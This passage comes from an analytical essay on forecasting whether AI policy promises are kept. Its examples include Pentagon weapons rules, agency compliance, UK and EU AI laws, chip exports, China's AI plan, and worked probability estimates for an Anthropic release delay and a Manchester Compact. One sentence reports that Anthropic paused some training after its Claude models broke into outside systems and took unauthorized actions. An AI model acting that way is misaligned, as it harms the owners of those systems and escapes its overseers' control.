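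Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon keeps the directive's promise of human judgment. Congress has asked for reports on approvals, but the public can't see which weapons passed a review, which got a waiver, or how much judgment a commander exercised. Congress may also change the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a House committee draft that tells the Pentagon to update the directive and a more detailed Senate draft with uncertain prospects. The new command and its budget are probably better evidence than the directive of how soon the United States will field more autonomous weapons.

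In April 2018, China's diplomats told the UN talks in Geneva that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China also defined these weapons so narrowly that its support for a ban is easy to misread. A weapon had to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances or target, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

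That definition would exclude a drone with an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon that fitted it, so the ban would have restricted China very little. The Chinese air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists China separately from both the supporters and the opponents of a ban.

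China's statement is best coded "untested", because China supported a treaty that doesn't exist and never promised to restrain itself without one. The talks were still deadlocked in March 2026. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states wanted binding language on "human judgment and control", which would require more than the American directive does.

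### Orders to a government's own agencies

A US president can give orders to federal agencies without a treaty or a new law, so such orders should be among the easier promises to keep. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) tested whether agencies had followed two executive orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three measures into 45 instructions, such as to publish a report within a set time, and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence of compliance. When an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

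According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified. The figure seems to be 27%, or 12 of the 45. The paper's text gives 11, but that would be 24%, and the three categories would then add up to only 44. The percentages for the individual measures fit 12 carried out, 7 not carried out and 26 unclear, once two apparently swapped column headings are corrected.

If agencies had quietly followed the instructions in all 26 unclear cases, the true rate would be 84%. The evidence was firmer for instructions to publish something, and agencies' compliance with those was poor. Only 5 of 41 agencies had posted a required plan for regulating AI, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. About half of the large agencies known to use AI had not published the required list of uses.

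Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of expertise and leadership, and orders that were vague about which agencies they covered. But several departments, including Education, Treasury and Transportation, posted lists or explanations after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. Because these departments responded soon after the bad publicity, inattention was probably a cause too. The researchers also mention that agencies may not take a departing president's orders seriously, and Trump signed one of the orders a month after losing the 2020 election.

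Newer counts give very different results.

| Count | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | 45 instructions from 2019 and 2020 | 27% verified, 58% unclear |
| Government Accountability Office, June 2024 | 13 selected instructions from President Biden's 2023 order | All carried out |
| Stanford HAI, October 2024 | Large agencies told to file AI compliance plans or say that they didn't use AI | 86% did |
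| Wilson Center, August 2026 | 103 recommendations in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan | 7% completed, 52% partly carried out, 32% not publicly verifiable |

The perfect score comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO picked instructions with clear expectations and a due date by March 2024, so the result can't be applied to vaguer orders. An earlier GAO review had found incomplete lists of AI uses. GAO later counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effect.

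The improvement is partly real. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies posted their plans by the deadline, and that the rest followed within weeks. But the 86% figure covers only large agencies. Of the 266 agencies the paper examined, only 30% had publicly named the chief AI officer that the Biden administration required.

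The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the government had done best on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. Those that needed construction, money from Congress or foreign agreement had gone more slowly. For example, the government had chosen sites for data centres, but none had yet been completed under the plan. AI companies have also been better at keeping promises to publish than at keeping their other promises.

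Governments can miss their own deadlines even for simple documents. In December 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to take action against state AI laws. Three of the steps were due on 11 March 2026, but *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported six weeks later that agencies had not completed or announced any of them. One was a Federal Trade Commission statement on when federal law overrides state laws that change AI models' outputs. The commission published a proposed version on 1 July (Moriarty, 2026), almost four months late, and took public comments until the end of the month (FTC, 2026). The White House clearly wanted these steps, so the delays are more likely due to a lack of capacity than to unwillingness. Axios also pointed out that agencies had little time to write new policies that would survive in court.

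Agencies can also comply with the order by reclassifying their systems so that it no longer applies. They had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on AI uses with a high impact on the public, or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 uses, while the Department of Energy had relabelled its two as not high-impact. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. Some of the relabelling may have been right, since Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But agencies classify their own systems, which gives them much the same freedom OpenAI had when it decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

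The promises in this group need separate codes. The Federal Trade Commission's deadline counts as "broken", though a draft of the statement did appear. Biden's 13 instructions count as "kept", but Trump still revoked his order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The safeguards were more durable, and an analyst told FedScoop that Trump's version retained a significant number of the Biden administration's practices. A forecaster who expected the whole order to disappear would have been wrong about some of the rules that affect agencies most.

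### Laws promised and postponed

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come within the next year.

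The government did not introduce the bill in 2025 and still had not done so by December 2026, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. *Business Quarter* reported that month that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles, the subject of his proposed compact, to come before a British bill.

Kyle's statement is "broken" because its deadline passed. The manifesto promise is "untested" because the government has until the next election, due by 2029, to keep it. The July wording was weaker than either because it said only that the government would "seek" to legislate, which it could do for years without producing a bill.

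Lack of capacity doesn't explain much of Labour's failure to pass its promised rules for leading AI developers. The party won a very large majority in 2024 and could have passed a short bill. In the same sentence of its manifesto, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and in 2025 Parliament passed a law against creating them. That ban had few powerful opponents, whereas rules for leading AI developers risked a quarrel with American companies and the Trump administration. The government also claims a good record on its less controversial AI promises. By its own assessment, in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, it had met 38 of 50 commitments after a year.

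The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and committed the EU to a three-year timetable.

| Rules | Original start | Later start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
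| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In July 2025, when companies were asking for a delay, a European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission proposed the delay that November, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. In the table, the first two rows count as "kept" and the last two as "revised before the test".

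Lack of capacity was a large part of the problem. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards for high-risk systems, and the European standards bodies had already said they would finish them late. Anyone who checked in July 2025 would have had good reason to doubt the spokesman. But the Commission also proposed loosening some of companies' duties that didn't depend on any standard, such as training their staff in AI, which suggests it had also become less enthusiastic about the original law.

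### Chip exports to China

Export licensing decisions show more clearly what the American government is willing to do, because it can grant or refuse licences without building anything or asking Congress. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded by making weaker ones for the Chinese market, including the H20.

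In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China "for the indefinite future". In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the change by saying that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. A week later, the administration said in its AI Action Plan that "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced AI computing was a matter of national security.

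On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and was only one generation behind Nvidia's best. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match, so that officials would consider applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming they should refuse them.

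The aim of denying China advanced computing can reasonably be coded "broken". The plan didn't name chips, so a defender could say that only the newest ones count. But the United States still required a licence for the H200 because of its computing power, and Lutnick's account of what China could buy held true for less than five months. Trump's statement in November 2025 that other countries would not get the most advanced Blackwell chips proved more accurate, since the January rule did not allow sales of those to China.

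The Wilson Center judged in August 2026 that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. That is a fair description of the basic restrictions, but it understates the change in how officials could apply them. The list of restricted chips did not reflect that change.

Export policy also changed with the administration. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries from May 2025. Trump's Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal two days before companies had to comply. A change of administration can't explain the H20 and H200 decisions, because Trump himself restricted the H20 and then released both chips.

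Sales of American chips to China depend on both governments, so a correct forecast of American licences would not have been enough to predict them. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, partly to help domestic chipmakers.

### China's plan for 2030

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for AI with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Its targets for the size of the core AI industry are the easiest to check.

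| Year | Target | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | About 151 billion (iResearch, a consultancy) or 303 billion (CAICT, a government research institute) |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion (industry ministry) |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Already passed, by the ministry's count |

These targets count as kept for 2020 and 2025, but that is weak evidence of the government's reliability. The two estimates for 2020 differ by a factor of two because they include different companies in the industry. A government that sets a target and also defines what counts toward it can easily meet it. The industry would also have grown a great deal without a plan, as it did in other countries.

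It is harder to tell whether China met the plan's goals for quality. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020 and for some of its technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025. China probably met the 2025 goal, since Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download, although the best American models are some months ahead. But that goal was undemanding, since it covered only "some technologies". The plan also called for "major breakthroughs" in basic theory, which there is no agreed way to judge.

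China's AI plan was a fairly good guide to the direction of the country's policy but a poor guide to which companies would succeed. In 2017 the government chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national work on particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. DeepSeek, the company that did the most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, came out of a hedge fund and was not one of them.

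People also disagree about whether the plan shows that China is racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI before China did. Those who think China is racing point to its goal of leading in AI by 2030, and to a 2023 statement in which the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to AGI. Sceptics reply that the plan is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government, and that a 2025 policy called "AI Plus" has the same emphasis, with a target of 90% adoption of some AI tools by 2030.

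Part of the argument is about how to translate the Chinese phrase for the 2030 goal, which can mean that China will be "the world's primary" centre of AI innovation or "a major" one. The first translation sounds like a bid for dominance, while the second comes close to describing China's present position. American analysts had a similar problem when they translated the ordinary Russian word for war as "war-fighting".

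Neither reading of the 2017 plan is strong evidence about China's aims today. The plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT made advanced AI a central concern of governments, so using it to describe Chinese aims in 2026 repeats the mistake of analysts in the 1980s who quoted Soviet texts from the 1950s. The emphasis on applications in newer policies is also weaker evidence than it looks. A government with no interest in AGI would stress applications, but so might one that wanted AGI and couldn't get enough chips to compete. A better sign of interest in AGI would be the state concentrating a large share of the country's best chips in one or two laboratories, which would make much less sense for a government interested mainly in using AI in factories and hospitals.

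### Telling the causes apart

The three kinds of failure often leave different traces in public.

| Cause | Sign visible from outside | Examples | How to adjust a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | The government had the power to act and did nothing, or did the opposite | H200 licences, the British bill | Lower the probability that it happens at all |
| Capacity | The government keeps working on it but delivers late or in part | The Federal Trade Commission's statement, much of the EU delay | Move the date back and expect a weaker version |
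| Continuity | A new government drops the policy soon after taking office | Biden's AI order, his chip rule | Treat the next change of government as a likely end date |

The signs are less reliable when a government has a reason to hide its motives. Leaders who have lost interest in a law may blame missing standards because that is less embarrassing than admitting to pressure from companies. A government that still wants the law will usually fund work on the standards, so letting that work stall suggests it may have changed its mind.

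The Autonomous Warfare Command seems to have the support of its leaders so far, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, so delay is probably a greater risk to it over the next two years than reversal. A forecaster could test this by checking whether the command has a confirmed commander and its own budget by the end of 2027.

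## Combining the evidence into a forecast

A sign such as a confirmed commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command is most useful to a forecaster who has decided in advance how much it should change the probability. That requires a starting probability and a rule for updating it. Choosing the inputs is harder than applying the rule, which is short.

### Splitting the forecast

For a conditional promise, a forecaster can estimate three probabilities separately:

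- Condition (*c*): the situation that the promise covers arises before the deadline.
- Survival (*s*): if it arises, the promise is still in force at that point.
- Follow-through (*f*): if the promise is still in force, the speaker does what it requires.

Multiplying them gives the chance that the promise leads to the act. The speaker might also do the same thing for another reason. If *o* is the chance of that in all the remaining cases, then:

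P(act) = *c* × *s* × *f* + (1 − *c* × *s* × *f*) × *o*

Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that passes a capability threshold. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that a model will pass it this year, a 70% chance that the promise will survive and an 80% chance that the developer will follow it. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance that the developer holds back a model under the promise. In the other 66% of cases, the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the developer holds back a model anyway, perhaps because it lacks chips. This adds about 7 points, so the total is about 40%, even though each of the first three probabilities was above 50%.

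Forecasters can easily overestimate a promise's chance of survival, because the forecast depends on whether the promise will still be in force once its condition is met. The chance of that is often much lower than the chance that the promise will last through an ordinary year. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pause clause when keeping it was about to become burdensome.

Survival and follow-through are both conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top human forecasters. An AI system's estimates of survival and follow-through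 therefore probably deserve less trust than its other forecasts.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show that published doctrine causes the conduct it predicts. Cautious companies may write strict policies and also delay risky releases, in which case the policy predicts the delay without influencing it. The policy is still useful for forecasting, but deleting it might hardly change the company's conduct.

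### Updating on new evidence

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster converts the probability to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3. If a statement is twice as likely to be made when the promised act is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

Doubling the odds again for every later statement from the same office would be a mistake. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the British prime minister would use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker an AI agreement. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) covered the same pledge a day later. Burnham repeated it on 30 November, and more articles followed. If a reader counted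 five reports as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 2, the odds would rise from 1:3 to 32:3, or 91%.

But an office that has announced a policy will usually repeat it, whether or not the policy is carried out. Suppose the chance of each repetition is 95% if the agreement is coming and 90% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for each repetition is then only 1.06, and four repetitions raise the probability of an agreement from 40% to about 45%. A second newspaper's report of the same speech only helps confirm that the first quoted it correctly.

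A repeated statement deserves more weight if repeating it has become awkward, for example after an ally has objected. Evidence from someone with different interests deserves even more. One American official's endorsement of the British plan would deserve more weight than several more speeches in London.

### Whether a capability threshold will be reached

Many AI promises apply only when a model becomes capable enough, so predicting when they will apply requires a forecast of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months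 would have worked well.

Some of the errors were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve any of the Millennium Prize problems that year, as Alexander notes. Mills reported that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

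There are exceptions. The research group Epoch AI found that forecasters expected 2025's top scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to be near 90%, but the best models ended the year closer to 80%. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September and counted four as misses, including forecasts by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Five is a tiny sample, though, and the site can count a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic.

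If a chief executive says that a model will pass some threshold in six months, a forecaster can spread the date evenly over six to 18 months, which gives a 50% chance within a year. If a panel of superforecasters puts that chance at 20%, a forecaster who gives the adjusted company estimate twice as much weight would get 40%. The weights should change if progress slows, because Todd examined a period of unusually fast progress.

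Todd's results are a reason to take leaders' forecasts seriously, but they aren't evidence about whether leaders will keep their promises. Executives see unreleased models, so they know things about next year's capabilities that outsiders don't. Whether they keep a promise depends on what the company would lose by keeping it and what its rivals do, and executives may not know that themselves. Anthropic, for example, correctly expected in 2023 that its models would soon need stronger safeguards, but later withdrew its promise to pause.

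The two kinds of trust can move a forecast in opposite directions. If a leader credibly says that dangerous capabilities are close, the promise's condition is more likely to be met, but the promise is less likely to survive because keeping it will soon mean giving up more.

### Will Anthropic delay another release?

On 24 November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". An outsider might have asked whether Anthropic would delay a frontier release on safety grounds within a year. That question stopped being useful six days later, when Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests) weren't good enough (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model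 to address security*).

A forecasting question has to exclude that pause to still be open. One version is "Between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027, will Anthropic say publicly that it postponed the general release of a frontier model by at least four weeks for safety or security reasons, not counting postponements it had disclosed by 30 November 2026?"

The probabilities below are illustrative. They start from what an outsider knew on 24 November, so that the news of 30 November counts as new evidence.

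The condition is that Anthropic has a new model ready and finds its safeguards inadequate. A 75% probability for this seems reasonable, because Mills's sources described internal models that were hard to control and capabilities have advanced faster than most people expected.

Survival means that Anthropic is still willing to delay a release when this happens. "May slow down" is not a binding promise, and the company could abandon the idea without announcing it. But it called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and would look bad if it reversed itself within a year. I estimate the probability of survival at roughly 80%.

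The estimate for follow-through is 60%, because Anthropic could fix a problem in two weeks or release the model only to selected customers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These two cases aren't a proper base rate, because a training pause is not a release delay and outsiders mostly learn of the delays that Anthropic chooses to mention.

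These inputs give 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 36%.

Anthropic might also postpone a release for another reason, such as a chip shortage or government intervention, and describe the delay as a safety measure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August both Anthropic and OpenAI faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. Manthorpe mentions in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration had also cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. A 15% chance of such a delay in the remaining 64% of cases adds about 10 points, for a total of 46%.

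The next evidence dates from 30 November. The spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to training six days earlier, so including it here would count it twice. The new facts were the pause in releases, the limits on internal use of a frontier model, and a transfer of staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

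The transfer is the most convincing part because it probably slows the next model. Other considerations weaken the evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Investors didn't punish the company for the November announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't. Even a sincere company has no reason to delay a model that passes all its tests.

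A likelihood ratio of 2 seems fair. It turns 46% into about 63%. Changing one input at a time gives these results.

| Input | Original value | New value | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 63% |
| Condition | 75% | 95% | 70% |
| Survival | 80% | 40% | 47% |
| Follow-through | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Other reasons | 15% | 30% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1 | 46% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 4 | 77% |

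An error in any one of these judgements would change the answer fairly little, but two or three errors in the same direction would change it a great deal. Cutting the minimum delay in the question's wording from four weeks to one would also raise follow-through, since companies often push back launches by a few days.

The forecast should change in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend its training delay. An extension would raise the probability of survival, but a long one would leave fewer new models whose release Anthropic could postpone before December 2027. If a competitor releases a much stronger model, the probability of survival should fall. If Congress required approval before release, a delay for other reasons would become more likely, even if Anthropic's attitude stayed the same.

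### Will there be a Manchester Compact with inspections?

On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

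The third aim comes closest to inspection, but it includes no requirement that developers let anyone in. For now, Britain is asking companies to be transparent and offering them evaluations by its AI Security Institute. Business Quarter reported that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Other governments therefore have no British inspection law to copy.

A testable version is "By 31 December 2027, will the United States, China and Britain all have signed or formally adopted a text under this initiative that obliges AI developers to accept independent inspection?" It includes "or formally adopted" because G20 leaders usually agree on declarations instead of signing treaties. Requiring the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, also seems right, since Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both on board.

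The condition that the United States and China are willing to join some text is given a probability of 70%, which is again illustrative. There are modest grounds for optimism. In the essay that disclosed the release pause, Amodei welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that advocated embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023, though it did not require inspections.

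The estimate for survival, the chance that Britain is still pushing for the compact when governments negotiate it, is 90%. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that Burnham has tied the compact to a 2027 summit in Manchester, so dropping it would be embarrassing. But according to Manthorpe, AI was not a priority for his team when he was about to take office. It became one within months and could lose that status again.

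Governments can agree on a text much more easily than on inspections, so follow-through needs two estimates here. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments adopt a text in time, and a 10% chance that such a text requires inspections. The second figure is low because the Biological Weapons Convention has gone without inspections for more than fifty years, and governments would have only about a year to write this text.

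The chance of an agreed text is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%, and the chance of one with inspections is 5%. A serious AI accident could also push governments into a stronger agreement than these estimates assume. Adding a 2% chance of that in the remaining cases brings the chance of an agreement with inspections to about 7%.

More speeches from London would hardly change the forecast, which would stay at 7% after rounding even if Britain were certain to keep pushing. If the United States and China were certain to join, it would rise to 9%. But if the chance of an inspection duty were 30% instead of 10%, the forecast would be 17%.

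The inputs also affect one another. British negotiators might persuade the United States and China to join by weakening the text. If that raised the chance of both joining to 90% but halved the chance of an inspection duty, the forecast would fall to 5%. News that both countries had joined could therefore be a reason to lower the forecast.

Useful evidence may come early, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Suppose this draft has an 80% chance of including mandatory inspections if the final text will have them, and a 20% chance if it won't. Seeing them in the draft would raise the forecast from 7% to 23%, and not seeing them would lower it to 2%. After that, the best evidence would be American or Chinese officials accepting or rejecting specific wording.

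### Errors that distort the inputs

A common error is to count untested promises as kept. If a company has kept six promises and broken two, and another 12 are untested, it has kept 75% of those tested. Counting the untested promises as kept raises the figure to 90%. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible is untested. Outsiders could hardly tell whether its condition had been met, because that depends on what the company believes.

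A revision can be only weak evidence of bad faith, though forecasters also sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company was insincere from the start, and that sincere companies revise 40% of their costly promises within three years while insincere ones revise 60%. A revision then raises the chance of insincerity only to 27%. It should cause a much larger drop in the estimated chance that the company's other costly promises will survive, whatever the motive was.

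Another error is to infer intention from capability alone, as American intelligence did with Soviet missiles after Sputnik. A finished, unreleased model is weak evidence that a developer plans to release it, because a developer that had decided to keep the model for internal use would have one too. Mills reported that people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Capability is mainly useful for estimating the condition, while inferring intention requires separate evidence, such as sales contracts or a launch date.

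### Scoring the forecasts and keeping a record

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

If Anthropic delays another release and no compact with inspections appears, the 63% forecast scores (0.63 − 1)², or 0.137, and the 7% forecast scores (0.07 − 0)², or 0.005. The average is 0.071. If Anthropic doesn't delay, the 63% forecast scores 0.397 and the average rises to 0.201. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 95% forecast of a delay would score 0.903 in that case.

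Forecasters can easily get a good average score on questions with obvious answers. For example, almost anyone would score well on whether a compact with inspections will happen by saying that it won't. Forecasters should therefore compare their score with the one they would have got by using a simple base rate on the same questions.

The record should contain, for each forecast:

- the exact question, its deadline and the source that will settle it;
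- a saved copy of the statement or policy, since companies replace the text on their websites;
- the value of every input, with a sentence explaining it;
- the evidence that would change the forecast, and by roughly how much;
- the date and reason for each update, without overwriting the earlier number.

Keeping a forecast's inputs separate makes it easier to learn from mistakes. If a forecast predicts a delay but Anthropic releases every model on time, its safeguards may have been good enough, or it may no longer have been willing to delay. The forecast would be equally wrong either way, but only the second explanation is a reason to give Anthropic's next statement less weight.

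Two forecasts are far too few to show whether someone forecasts well, and both take about a year to settle. A forecaster could add questions that settle sooner, such as whether the AI Security Institute publishes its standards before the Miami meeting, whether Anthropic starts training its next model in January, and whether its next risk report appears by the end of February 2027.
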